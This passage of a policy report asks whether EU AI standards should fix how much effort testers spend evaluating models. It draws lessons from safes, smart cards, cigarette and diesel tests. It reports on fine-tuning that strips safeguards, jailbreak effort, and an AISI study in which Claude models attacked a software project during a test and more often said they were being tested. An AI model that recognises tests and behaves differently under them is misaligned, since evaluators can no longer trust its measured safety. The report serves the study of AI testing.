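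Other researchers have studied how much fine-tuning a model can withstand before it gains a capability its developer tried to keep out. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of such text. Earlier safeguards, added after the main training, often failed within a few hundred steps.

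O'Brien and colleagues caution that 10,000 steps is "not a very large amount". Each attempt took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, which would cost about $100 at a rental price of $3 per processor-hour. Anyone who could run such a test could also run it for longer. The researchers think good training data may be harder to obtain than computing power, since the collection they drew on and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to produce.

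The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. A test of what the model knows would miss this, so fine-tuning a model is no substitute for testing it with tools.

The amount of fine-tuning needed also depends on how the developer trained the model. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, suppressed medical knowledge during training, using it as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. To match an unfiltered model on medical text, their one-billion-parameter model needed more than 20 times as many fine-tuning tokens as one trained on filtered data without this suppression. A minimum number of fine-tuning tokens set by a standard could therefore be enough for one model but far too low for another.

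A measured figure may not hold when someone else repeats the test. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) re-examined two safeguards that other researchers had presented as resistant to fine-tuning. Small changes to the test settings could make the safeguards much less effective. In some cases, repeating the same test a few times with the training data in a different random order was enough. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) re-tested the *Deep Ignorance* models and found that their measured resistance also depended on the test set-up.

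A claim such as "withstands 10,000 steps" means little without the exact settings and the number of repeats. A committee could require developers to vary the settings, which would probably reveal more than running more steps in a single configuration.

AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 found that the time experts needed to get past safeguards that block harmful requests rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. If a standard fixed the number of hours of testing, then as safeguards got stronger, failing to get past them in that time would be weaker evidence that they cannot be bypassed.

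### How long a measured level stays valid

A level of effort that was sufficient for testing one model may be too low for its successor. Before November 2025, a tester could reasonably have concluded from AISI's cyber tests that extra tokens mostly did little to improve results. That conclusion did not hold for models released that month. If a committee had fixed a token budget in October 2025 using the best evidence available, its standard would have been out of date within weeks.

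A test with a fixed token budget also misses part of the progress between models. AISI estimated the growth in the best models' time horizon over the previous year. The trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million, because newer models gain more from a larger budget. A fixed test can therefore understate capability by more with each generation. AISI's published cyber curves cover models released up to April 2026, so a committee would need new measurements for later models.

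A model's test result can also become outdated as computing gets cheaper. AISI points out that, as token prices fall, attackers can afford budgets that were once too expensive. Requiring the developer to repeat the test on a set date would help, whereas a higher initial budget would only postpone the problem.

AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", beyond which more computing no longer lets a model solve harder tasks. A method for finding these budgets would suit a standard better than a fixed number of tokens, because testers could repeat it for each new model. The result would still depend on the scaffold and the tasks, since performance can level off when the scaffold limits the model.

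Irregular proposes another measure, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This cost tends to fall as the budget grows, then rises once the extra budget goes mostly to attempts that have already gone wrong. The lowest point is a good estimate of what an attack would cost an efficient attacker. It is less useful as an upper limit on capability, because a government or a rich criminal group might pay much more for a single success.

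### What the experiments cannot show about real attackers

Laboratory tests leave out obstacles that real attackers face. In AISI's cyber tests, the model learned whether it had succeeded and could try again without being caught. Wallace and colleagues estimated that their fine-tuned model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of those at professional level. They think a well-resourced attacker working on a private copy of some software might manage that many, but that the number would probably deter someone who wants to stay hidden on a live system. A realistic number of test attempts therefore depends on the attacker.

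Unlike testers, real attackers can also spend months on one target, combine several models and use data that no evaluator has. Many of the biology tests use harmless questions as a substitute for dangerous work, so a high score does not prove that someone could carry out that work in a laboratory.

The experiments measure what a model can do with a given budget, but not how much money, time or skill attackers will use. A committee would need other evidence for that, such as investigations of past attacks and records of misuse. Without it, the committee could measure the effect of a 50-million-token budget precisely and still choose the wrong budget.

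## Standards in other fields that fix how hard a tester must attack

Standards committees for safes, doors and smart cards have already quantified an attacker's effort, partly by expert judgement. For safes, a formula converts the testers' minutes and tools into a score. For doors and windows, the committee set the tools and time in advance. In IT security certification, such as that for smart cards, evaluators give points for the time, skill and equipment an attack needs, and a product must resist every attack that scores below a chosen total.

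### Safes: a score for minutes and tools

EN 1143-1, the European standard for safes and strongrooms, grades a safe by how much work it takes to break in. Department of Standards Malaysia's *Secure storage units* (2014) reproduces the 2012 edition. CEN replaced that edition in 2019 but kept the same approach, according to *Classification concepts in Burglary Standardization* (2020), a comparison of more than 50 burglary standards by the security industry association ESSA.

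Testers attack the safe with real tools and time each tool while it is in use. They then calculate:

resistance value = (total minutes × highest tool coefficient) + sum of the tools' basic values

The coefficient reflects how likely a tool's noise, smoke or fumes are to give the burglar away. It runs from 5 per minute for small hand tools to 35 per minute for the heaviest machines, which testers may use only on strongrooms. The basic value is added once to account for obtaining the tool, carrying it to the site and knowing how to use it.

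Suppose the testers use a 1,350-watt electric hammer, a chisel bit and a long crowbar. The hammer has a coefficient of 10 and a basic value of 25, and the bit and crowbar add 4 and 7, bringing the total basic value to 36. The team makes a hole 12.5 centimetres across in six minutes, which gives 6 × 10 + 36 = 96 resistance units. In a second attack with the same tools, it makes an opening 35 centimetres across in nine minutes, which gives 126. Grade III requires at least 80 units for the small hole and 120 for the large one, so the safe meets Grade III but not Grade IV, which requires 120 and 180.

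The testers study the drawings, may try out ideas beforehand, and must choose the tools and plan that they expect to produce the lowest score. An 800-watt hammer has a lower coefficient and a lower basic value, so it would give a lower score if it worked just as fast.

EN 1143-1 sets no minimum testing time. Testers continue until more work would add nothing to the grading, for example because the attack has already scored higher than an earlier one. Only two people may work on the safe at a time, and nobody may pick the lock, which has its own standard.

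This formula is workable because steel, concrete and drills change slowly, and because testers know they have succeeded exactly when a block of set dimensions fits through the hole. The result still depends on the team's skill, so the committee recommended that laboratories obtain accreditation, an outside check of their competence, and take part in joint tests and audits.

ESSA reports that laboratory testers usually break into safes several times faster than burglars, because they practise regularly, have the drawings and get several tries. A safe's score is therefore a cautious estimate of what a burglar would need.

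The tool values are the weakest part of the method. ESSA calls their allocation subjective and says the necessary compromises often delay new editions. It also wants committees to recheck such standards every few years because the risks change.

### Doors and windows: set tools and set minutes

EN 1627 to 1630 sort burglar-resistant doors, windows and shutters into resistance classes. Each class from RC2 upwards specifies the tools for a manual attack and the number of minutes it lasts. Buildwise (2023), a Belgian building research institute, explains that the tool sets are cumulative, so a tester working at RC3 can also use the RC2 tools. The table combines figures from two suppliers' guides, Thermosash's *Summary Resistance Classes DIN EN 1627-1630* (2022) and SITEC's *What is burglary resistance?*.

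| Class | Examples of tools added | Minutes of attack | Minutes for the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| RC2 | Screwdrivers, wedges, pliers, saws | 3 | 15 |
| RC3 | Crowbar, locksmith's hammer, hand drill | 5 | 20 |
| RC4 | Axe, chisels, bolt cutter, cordless drill | 10 | 30 |

RC1 covers basic protection against kicking and pushing, while RC5 and RC6 add power tools such as disc grinders. The whole test lasts longer than the attack because testers need time to change tools and rest.

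This method is simpler than the one for safes, but it reveals less. A three-minute attack cannot distinguish a door that would give way after four minutes from one that would hold for an hour. A report that an AI model failed fifty attempts has the same limitation.

The length of a test in minutes also means little without the list of tools testers may use. ESSA gives the example of UL 291, an American standard for cash machines. It has two levels with the same 15-minute test, but the higher level offers at least four times as much security because testers may use better tools. A rule on AI testing that specified the number of attempts or hours but not the scaffold would create the same confusion.

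A shared tool list leaves some problems unsolved. ESSA points out that RC3 allows about 30 tools and does not distinguish between a door that opens with a single Allen key and one that takes a hammer, wedges, a crowbar, a hacksaw and a drill to open. The classes also have no fixed relation to each other, so a manufacturer that wants a higher class usually needs a completely new test.

Some committees have replaced the human attacker with a machine. Under EN 356, a machine strikes security glass with an axe, 30 times for class P6B and 50 times for P7B. Different laboratories usually get the same result, which makes the rule easy to enforce. But a machine cannot adapt, and ESSA warns that a lock cylinder can pass an automated drilling test and still give way to a skilled burglar with a drill. Developers who test an AI model with an automated set of prompts likewise get consistent results, but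 a model that passes may still fail against a skilled attacker.

Fixed attack times work for doors because the expected burglar is well understood, uses ordinary tools and has little time before someone notices. National bodies can still disagree about a standard. According to the foreword of BSI's *Pedestrian doorsets, windows, curtain walling, grilles and shutters* (2021), the UK committee voted against the 2021 editions, but BSI had to publish them as British Standards because it belongs to CEN. A national standards body that voted against a European standard on AI testing would also have to publish it.

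### Common Criteria: points for what an attack needs

The Common Criteria, published as ISO/IEC 15408, are an international framework for certifying the security of IT products such as smart cards and network equipment. The companion handbook, *CEM:2022* (2022), is also known as ISO/IEC 18045. One of its annexes explains how to score attack potential, the effort that an attack requires.

Suppose an attacker wants to extract a secret key from an office's encryption device. The table scores the attack on the handbook's five factors.

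| Factor | Possible points | This attack | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0–19 | Three weeks | 4 |
| Expertise | 0–8 | One expert | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0–11 | A manual shared under a confidentiality agreement | 3 |
| Window of opportunity | 0–10 | Two weeks' access to the device | 4 |
| Equipment | 0–9 | Standard | 0 |
| Total | | | 17 |

In the handbook, a total of up to 9 points is Basic, 10 to 13 is Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 is Moderate and 20 to 24 is High. This attack totals 17 points, so it requires Moderate attack potential.

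Whether the device passes depends on the level of vulnerability analysis its manufacturer chose, from AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5. At level 3, the device has to resist attackers with up to Enhanced-Basic potential, so the attack would not count against it. At level 4, it also has to resist attackers with Moderate potential, so it would fail.

The level also determines how far the evaluators must test. At level 4, they do not have to test for weaknesses that only an attacker above Moderate could exploit. If they find one anyway, they report it as a residual vulnerability. They also report the approach and depth of their testing so the authority overseeing the evaluation can judge the effort. The framework therefore sets the attacker's strength and leaves most of the test plan to the evaluators.

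A score can fall sharply when an attack becomes public. Suppose someone turned the attack on the encryption device into a free program that a layman could run in an hour. Time, expertise and knowledge would then each score 0, and brief access to the device would score 1, so the total would fall from 17 to 1. The unchanged device would fail at every level. A jailbreak posted online could have the same effect on an AI model's safeguards.

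The handbook also has a worked example that depends on the number of attempts. A system uses pass numbers that have at least four digits, no repeated digit and no simple sequence such as 7, 6, 5, 4. In the worst case, a user picks only four digits, which leaves 5,026 possible numbers. An attacker would need 2,513 guesses on average, and the system's lockout rule allows 60 an hour, so a successful attack takes about 42 hours. The handbook gives this attack a score of 1.

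Evaluators can calculate this without trying any guesses, because the design fixes the chance that any one guess is right. With a general-purpose AI model, they do not know the chance that any one attack will succeed.

The handbook acknowledges that the points are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for different technologies. Evaluators can choose intermediate values, and two moderate weaknesses may together make a product easier to attack than either score indicates. The system is still workable because manufacturers must state which attacker their product can resist, evaluators see the design documents, and an evaluation authority can settle how to apply the points.

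### Smart cards: a list of attacks that experts keep up to date

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) set up the EUCC, the EU's own certification scheme based on the Common Criteria. Separate "state-of-the-art documents" explain how to apply the scheme to particular technologies. The one for smart cards is *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), published by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

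Its scoring system replaces the handbook's general one. Evaluators score each attack twice, once for finding it and once for repeating it on another card with the first attacker's instructions, and add the two scores. A card at the highest level must resist every practical attack that scores below 31 points. If the first attack reveals a master key shared by all cards, repeating it adds no points, because the instructions already contain the key. This approach suits AI jailbreaks, which may be hard to find but can take almost no effort to copy.

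ENISA also says that testing a new chip at the highest level should take about three person-months in total, after the evaluators have analysed its likely weaknesses. Testing a product built on an already certified chip should take one to three person-months. ENISA says that "no rigid rules can be given", but a laboratory that departs from the guidance must justify this to the certification body.

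A committee could borrow this arrangement for AI, because it sets a normal amount of work for testers and requires them to explain any departure from it. Three person-months is about 60 working days, fewer than the 100 that five testers would work over the Code of Practice's example period. The number of person-days alone therefore does not show that AI tests are shallow, although a smart card does far fewer things than a general-purpose model.

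Evaluators may also work on "open samples", chips on which they can run their own programs or switch off some protections. This lets them find weak spots faster, much as AI testers use a version of a model that does not refuse requests. The evaluators then calculate one score for the attack they carried out, adding points for how hard it would be for an attacker to get an open sample, and another based on the estimated effort without one. The lower score normally counts, so the developer gets no credit for a protection that an attacker could easily avoid.

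The same document contains a catalogue of attacks, such as disturbing a chip with voltage spikes or working out a key from its power use. Laboratories must consider every attack but do not have to carry out all of them. They agree with the certification body which ones to carry out, and ENISA encourages them to look for new attacks. The public text only outlines the attacks, and the certification bodies hold the details. An AI standard could similarly make its rules on effort public and restrict access to its test material.

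Experts from chip and card manufacturers, software suppliers, laboratories, certification bodies and service providers compile the catalogue. They work through an industry initiative and a hardware-attacks subgroup of SOG-IS, a group of European government security bodies. Slides from the 2012 CARDIS smart-card research conference already describe this work as deciding "what attacks to try" and "how to interpret results". Version 2.7 of the experts' scoring guide was in use in 2012, and the current EU document builds on version 3.2.1.

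ENISA says the catalogue is updated "as necessary" and sets no timetable. Version 2 is dated February 2025. The European Cybersecurity Certification Group, which represents national authorities, endorsed it on 11 March, but it became binding only after the Commission listed it in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462*, adopted on 8 December. The legal step took nine months, although version 2 mainly clarified some rules on access to information and added a reference to another document.

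The scheme originally listed these documents without version numbers. An earlier amendment, reproduced on the Norwegian legal website Europalov, provided for naming the version that applies. Manufacturers now know which rules bind them, but adopting a new version requires another regulation. Under the December 2025 regulation, new versions apply to certifications that start after those versions take effect, and evaluations already under way can continue under the old ones.

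This delay does less harm than it could, because laboratories can try a new attack before it enters the catalogue. The catalogue sets the minimum they must consider, and the wider duty to resist a strong attacker still applies. A nine-month delay would matter much more if a committee limited AI testers to a list of elicitation techniques.

Under the European Commission's rules, a certified product can also be reassessed when the threat environment changes, even if the product has not. The certification body then confirms, replaces or withdraws the certificate. If the product changes in a way that may weaken its security, it needs a new evaluation. Both rules would suit AI models, since developers keep updating them and users keep finding new ways to get more out of them.

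Fixed effort is workable for smart cards because laboratories, manufacturers and certification bodies form a small community that knows the same attacks and argues over the same scores. A developer can challenge a laboratory's calculation, and the certification body decides if they cannot agree. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025) applies the same approach to payment terminals and similar equipment, with its own scoring table.

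### Which of them carry a presumption of conformity

EN 1143-1 is a European standard but not a harmonised one. EVS's *Secure storage units* (2019), an entry in the Estonian standards body's catalogue, lists no EU directive or regulation for it. Its grades still matter to buyers and insurers, and the Malaysian edition has a table of recommended insurance values for each grade. EN 1627 to 1630 do not carry a presumption of conformity either. They classify doors by how well they resist burglars, and a customer or a national building rule may require a particular class.

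The Common Criteria are international standards and create no presumption of conformity under EU law by themselves, but a certificate from an EU scheme can create one if another law provides for it. Under Article 42(2) of the AI Act, if a high-risk AI system has a certificate from an EU cybersecurity scheme whose reference appears in the Official Journal, authorities must presume that the system meets the Act's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the certificate covers them.

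EU law therefore already allows a certificate based on scored attacks to support a presumption of conformity, but Article 42(2) does not cover the evaluation duty in Article 55.

### Which conditions AI models meet

The most important condition is that the task changes slowly, and testing AI models does not meet it. An electric hammer bought next year will open a safe about as fast as one bought today, so a committee can keep the tool's coefficient unchanged for years. AISI's cyber tests showed how quickly new models can make a token budget too small. The five factors in a points table for elicitation could stay the same for longer, but a committee would have to keep revising the points.

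AI models also face less predictable attackers than safes do. EN 1143-1 can rate each tool by its risk of detection because every burglar has to worry about noise and alarms. A person who misuses a model through the developer's own service faces a similar risk, since the developer may notice and close the account. Someone who has downloaded an open model faces no such risk and can keep trying for months. A scoring system for AI attacks would have to rate these two cases differently, much as the Common Criteria handbook gives no points for unlimited access with no risk of detection.

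Slides from GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body that writes specifications for secure chips, describe similar problems with connected devices. For these devices, remote attacks matter more than physical ones. Manufacturers also patch the devices regularly, whereas smart cards are often hard to update. GlobalPlatform calls the scaling of attacks "catastrophic" and says evaluators have not really considered attacks made up of several parts.

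GlobalPlatform's concerns about connected devices apply at least as strongly to AI models. Once someone posts a working attack prompt, thousands of people can copy it the same day. A user can also split a dangerous task into several requests that each look harmless, and a test that scores each request separately would miss the combined result.

Success in a simulated cyberattack is about as clear as a block passing through a hole in a safe, because the model either gets into the target computer or does not. Success is harder to recognise in biology, where testers often rely on harmless substitute questions. A committee could therefore set the required testing effort for cyberattacks sooner than for biological weapons.

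AI testing could fairly easily meet the condition on laboratories, although it does not yet. A developer can give several laboratories the same model, prompts and scaffold and let them repeat a test hundreds of times, whereas safe testers destroy part of every safe they attack. But the AI Act does not require accredited laboratories for general-purpose models, and no certification body settles disputes about how hard a laboratory tried. Joint tests would at least show how much the results depend on the testing team. Without that information, a committee could not tell whether a fixed number of hours meant the same thing in two laboratories.

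Fixing the amount of effort is also less risky when testers are better than the attackers they imitate, as laboratories that test safes usually are. AI testers may have only a few weeks with a new model, while its users have much longer and can share what they learn. If a committee based its figure on today's AI tests, that figure would therefore be more likely to underestimate attackers than the figures for safes are.

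## Cases in which a fixed test missed what it was meant to measure

The standards for safes and smart cards have lasted, but other fixed tests, for cigarettes, vacuum cleaners, diesel cars and cryptographic hardware, have given badly misleading results. EU law prescribed the first three of these tests, so companies did not have the choice of another method that a harmonised standard allows.

### Cigarettes: the holes in the filter

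EU law limits the smoke from one cigarette to 10 mg of tar, 1 mg of nicotine and 10 mg of carbon monoxide. Directive 2014/40 requires manufacturers to measure these amounts with methods from the international standards body ISO, in which a machine smokes the cigarette. Many filters have tiny ventilation holes that a smoker's fingers and lips cover. The machine leaves them open, so air dilutes the smoke it measures.

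In 2018 the Dutch public health institute, RIVM, tested 100 cigarette brands with a method that tapes shut the ventilation holes in the filter. It measured 2 to 26 times as much tar as manufacturers had reported, 2 to 17 times as much nicotine and 2 to 20 times as much carbon monoxide. All but one of the cigarettes exceeded the legal limits.

For RIVM's *What exactly do cigarette smokers inhale?* (2023), the institute tested all filter cigarettes sold in the Netherlands with a method from the World Health Organization (WHO), which also blocks the holes. No brand met the limits for tar or carbon monoxide, and only three met the limit for nicotine. The results also changed how brands compared with each other:

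| Brand | Tar reported under the ISO method | Tar measured under the WHO method |
|---|---|---|
| Marlboro Prime | 1 mg | 17 mg |
| Karelia S crème | 3 mg | 30 mg |
| Marlboro Red | 10 mg | 28 mg |

Under the ISO method, Karelia S crème cigarettes seemed to have less than a third of the tar of Marlboro Red. With the filter ventilation holes blocked, they had slightly more tar than Marlboro Red, so the official test failed even to rank the two brands correctly.

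The holes explain only part of the difference, because the WHO method also takes larger and more frequent puffs. No machine setting matches every smoker, and the average gap in real use may be smaller than the most extreme results suggest. TabakNee's *So the tobacco industry can just keep on cheating?* (2026), an article on a Dutch anti-smoking website, puts the average in real use at two to three times the ISO figures.

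In 2018, the Dutch Youth Smoking Prevention Foundation and 14 other organisations asked the country's product safety authority to take cigarettes that broke the limits off the market. The authority refused, and a Rotterdam court referred the dispute to the EU Court of Justice, which ruled in February 2022 (C-160/20). According to the court's press release *Filter cigarettes* (2022), the judges upheld the rule that manufacturers must use the ISO methods. They did not consider the studies that the Dutch court had cited, because these appeared after lawmakers had adopted the directive in April 2014.

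But the Court also held that the ISO methods did not bind the general public, because the EU had not published them in its Official Journal. If they did not bind the foundation, the Dutch court had to check the limits with a method suited to how people actually smoke. In November 2022 the Rotterdam court gave the authority six weeks to start enforcing the limits properly (DutchNews.nl, 2022).

That success did not last. On appeal, a Dutch tribunal asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether the foundation could still reject the ISO methods if it had been able to read them. The Court ruled in April 2026 that the foundation could not (*Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes*, 2026). It added that people must have free access to such standards, at the EU's expense. The case then went back to the Dutch tribunal, and TabakNee now sees a change to the directive as the only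 way to correct the test.

A weak clause in a harmonised standard would be easier to challenge than one in the AI Act itself. Authorities can rebut a presumption of conformity, and in *James Elliott* the Irish court was free to look beyond the standard's methods. Lawmakers would give up some of that flexibility if they wrote a fixed number of test attempts into the Act.

### Vacuum cleaners: the empty dust container

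From September 2014, vacuum cleaners sold in the EU had to carry a label that graded their energy efficiency from A to G. Commission Regulation 665/2013 based the grade on tests with an empty dust container. Many vacuum cleaners lose suction as they fill up, so the test could make them look better than they were in use. In 2013 Dyson, which makes bagless cleaners, challenged the regulation, arguing that the test favoured its competitors' bagged machines.

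The General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, dismissed the challenge in November 2015. The Court of Justice overturned that judgment in May 2017 and sent the case back (Agence Europe, *Court of Justice asks General Court to re-examine Dyson case*). The General Court annulled the regulation on 8 November 2018 (T-544/13 RENV).

The directive that empowered the Commission to write the label rules required tests under realistic conditions. According to the General Court of the European Union's *The General Court annuls the regulation on the energy labelling* (2018), tests with an empty container did not reflect conditions "as close as possible to actual conditions of use". The judges treated this requirement as an essential element of the directive, which the Commission had no power to disregard. In a passage quoted by Courthouse News, they called this finding "sufficient" to decide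 the case.

The Commission had argued that no reproducible test with a partly filled container existed, according to Compliance & Risks' *European General Court Annuls Energy Label for Vacuum Cleaners* (2018). This was a serious argument, because a label is useless if two laboratories give the same machine different grades. The General Court still annulled the regulation, because the Commission had to meet the directive's requirement for realistic conditions.

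A committee on AI testing would face the same conflict between repeatability and realism. A laboratory can easily repeat a set of multiple-choice questions, but a long simulated cyberattack with many tools is closer to real misuse and harder to reproduce. However, Article 55 of the AI Act requires protocols that reflect the state of the art and does not mention actual conditions of use. Someone challenging the citation of a shallow AI standard therefore could not simply copy Dyson's argument, and would have to show that realistic tools and running times are part of the state of the art.

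The annulment removed the flawed test without replacing it. The European Environmental Bureau, a federation of environmental groups, warned in *EU court annuls energy labels for vacuum cleaners* (2018) that significant energy savings could be lost if the label disappeared.

### Diesel cars: software that recognised the test

Until 2017, a new car model in the EU had to pass an emissions test on rollers in a laboratory. The driver followed a fixed sequence of speeds, the New European Driving Cycle, for just under 20 minutes. Manufacturers knew the sequence in advance, and software in a car could recognise it.

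Researchers exposed the problem by driving cars fitted with portable measuring equipment on ordinary roads. In 2011 the Commission's Joint Research Centre, which now also advises on AI standards, reported that on the road, diesel cars emitted several times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University published road tests of three diesel cars, done for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit and another 5 to 20 times, although both had met the limit in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

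In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software that recognised the official test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed and how long the engine had been running. The car ran its emission controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road. Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. EU law already banned such "defeat devices", but a laboratory that always ran the expected test sequence could not find them.

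Apart from the cheating, the European emissions test was weak because it used gentle acceleration and mild temperatures. Many diesel cars from other manufacturers also exceeded the limits on the road.

Since September 2017, new models have also had to meet a nitrogen oxide limit during a road trip of 90 to 120 minutes. The rules set ranges for speed, temperature and altitude, but traffic makes every trip different, so a manufacturer cannot program a car for one known sequence. Regulators at first allowed road emissions of up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit, and later lowered that ceiling. They also kept a laboratory test, with a new, more demanding cycle.

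AI models can also recognise tests. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in October 2026, reports on replays of a cybersecurity test in which a Claude model had attacked a real software project. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but their output more often included statements that they were being tested. Their lower attack rate is therefore weaker evidence of how they would behave in real use.

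### Cryptographic hardware: too few measurements

A chip's power use varies slightly with the data it processes. An attacker who records the power use many times can sometimes work out a secret key from these variations. ISO/IEC 17825, an international standard first published in 2016, specifies how laboratories should test cryptographic hardware for such leaks. It applies to devices being evaluated for Level 3 or 4, the two highest security levels in a related standard.

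The tester records the device's power use while it encrypts the same input repeatedly, and then while it encrypts random inputs. Each recording is called a trace. A statistical test, the t-test, compares the two groups' average power use at every point in time. The device fails if the averages differ significantly at any point and differ again at the same point in a second set of traces. The 2016 edition fixed the number of traces at 10,000 for Level 3 and 100,000 for Level 4. Of the four cases, this rule is most like fixing the number of attempts in an AI test.

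In 2019 Whitnall and Oswald, in *A Critical Analysis of ISO 17825*, calculated what these numbers could detect. They measured the size of a leak, *d*, as the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the traces vary. Suppose that the tester accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of missing a leak at one point. The number of traces needed is then:

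*N* = 4 × (1.96 + 1.645)² / *d*² ≈ 52 / *d*²

Finding a leak half as large takes four times as many traces. Whitnall and Oswald attacked three real devices to see which leaks mattered in practice. The smallest leak that helped them recover a key had a *d* of about 0.04. They also considered leaks with a *d* of 0.001, because other researchers had broken well-protected devices with up to 500 million traces.

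| Size of the leak (*d*) | Traces needed for a single test | Traces needed with the required repeat | Chance that a Level 3 test finds it | Chance that a Level 4 test finds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 32,487 | 76,615 | 9% | 99% |
| 0.001 | About 52 million | About 123 million | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The chances in the table include the repeat and apply to a leak at one point. Many devices leak at several points, which makes it easier to find at least one leak. In an example with 30 leaks, a Level 3 test had a 93% chance of finding at least one if each was of size 0.04, but only a 2% chance if each was of size 0.001.

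Whitnall and Oswald also found that secure devices could fail the test. They read the standard as allowing a 5% chance of a false alarm at each point, and a trace can have thousands of points. Even with the repeat, a secure device with only 600 points per trace would fail more than half the time. They concluded that a laboratory that followed the standard exactly would fail almost every device.

*WiP*, Saarinen's paper on testing newer kinds of encryption, describes the 2016 edition as using a much stricter threshold. If so, false alarms would be rare, but the test would miss even more small leaks. In both accounts, the fixed numbers did not give laboratories reliable levels of confidence.

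Whitnall and Oswald think the numbers of traces were so low because they came from an older American standard based on actual attacks. An attacker looking for a particular weakness needs fewer traces than a tester searching for any sign of a leak. An AI standards committee could make a similar mistake if it took the number of attempts from jailbreak tests and applied it to tests of long cyberattacks.

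The standards bodies published a revised edition in January 2024, which may differ from the 2021 working draft that Saarinen describes. According to Saarinen, the draft dropped the fixed numbers of traces and instead set the size of the leak that a test must be able to find, 0.04 for Level 3 and 0.01 for Level 4. The tester would calculate the number of traces from the error rates and correct for the many points tested. Finding a leak of 0.01 takes about 520,000 traces before that correction by Whitnall and Oswald's formula, five times the old Level 4 number.

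The new edition (ISO/IEC, 2024) also makes more modest claims. Its introduction limits the method to low or medium assurance and warns that attackers with more resources may still break a device that has passed.

The t-test has limits that more traces cannot remove. *The Price of Peeking* (2026) reports that such tests still dominate practice. *Beyond TVLA* (2026) compares the t-test with a newer test that can detect differences other than a shift in the average. On a device running a neural network, the newer test consistently found a leak once it had about 20,000 traces per group, while the t-test result was still close to its threshold at 25,000. This result comes from one implementation, but it fits Whitnall and Oswald's warning that a test of averages misses other kinds of leak.

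### What kind of failure each case was

The vacuum cleaner label failed because the test conditions were unrealistic. The cigarette test had the same fault, made worse because manufacturers could lower their official figures by putting more holes in the filter. Volkswagen cheated on a test that its software could recognise. The hardware standard required too little effort to find small leaks and relied on a technique that misses some leaks altogether.

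More measurements would have corrected only one of the four mistakes, too little effort. Testing a thousand cigarettes on the ISO smoking machine would have given a very precise figure for smoke that differs from what people inhale. An AI standard that set only the number of attempts would also leave developers free to make the other three mistakes.

### How long the corrections took

| Test | Public evidence or challenge | Correction | Time taken |
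|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | RIVM's measurements, 2018 | None by April 2026 | Almost eight years so far |
| Vacuum cleaners | Dyson's court case, 2013 | Annulment, November 2018 | Five years |
| Diesel cars | Joint Research Centre's road tests, 2011 | Binding road limits, September 2017 | Six years |
| Cryptographic hardware | Whitnall and Oswald's analysis, 2019 | Revised edition, January 2024 | About four years |

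Companies may know about a flaw in a test much earlier. *Tar levels in cigarettes fifteen times higher than legal limits*, an article by the French anti-smoking group Génération Sans Tabac, reports that Philip Morris International developed its own test in the 1970s, which measured three times as much tar as the current protocol does. An AI developer's engineers could likewise know from their daily work that a required test understates their model's risks.

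The hardware standard took the least time to correct, perhaps because a technical committee could revise it without a court case or new legislation. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern. Even four years would be a long time for a test of AI models, which can become outdated within months.

### What the fixed tests achieved

These cases are known because the tests failed, so they cannot show how often fixed tests fail. Even the flawed tests had benefits. The vacuum cleaner label gave buyers a common scale, and the hardware standard offers what ISO/IEC call a "push-button" approach, which laboratories can repeat at moderate cost.

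Fixed tests also made some of the errors easier to find. The West Virginia researchers could see that something was wrong with the Volkswagens because the same cars had met the limit in a standard laboratory test. Whitnall and Oswald could calculate the hardware standard's error rates because it was public and contained specific numbers. Outsiders could not calculate error rates for a clause that required only "adequate" testing.

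## How long European standards take, and how fast testing techniques change

Outsiders can check a specific number in a standard, but the number goes out of date. How much that matters depends on how long the standards bodies and the Commission take and how far AI models advance in the meantime. The first standard under the AI Act took about 41 months to go from the Commission's request to legal effect.

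### The record so far

The Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards on 22 May 2023, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter that opened an inquiry into the process. The two bodies missed the original deadline. The European Parliament reports that they also missed the next one, which fell only two months after the amended request. The table tracks EN 18286, the quality management standard.

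| Date | Step | Months since the request |
|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2023 | The Commission issues its first request | 0 |
| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the first deadline | 23 |
| June 2025 | The Commission issues an amended request | 25 |
| August 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the second deadline | 27 |
| October 2025 | EN 18286 goes to public enquiry, when anyone can comment on the draft | 29 |
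| 11 June 2026 | Formal approval closes | 37 |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt the standard | 38 |
| 14 October 2026 | The Commission's citation gives it legal effect | 41 |

Drafting took about 29 of the 41 months. Enquiry and approval took between eight and nine months, and the Commission needed three more after adoption. EN 18286 is the quickest of the requested standards, since JTC 21 was still developing all the others in October 2026.

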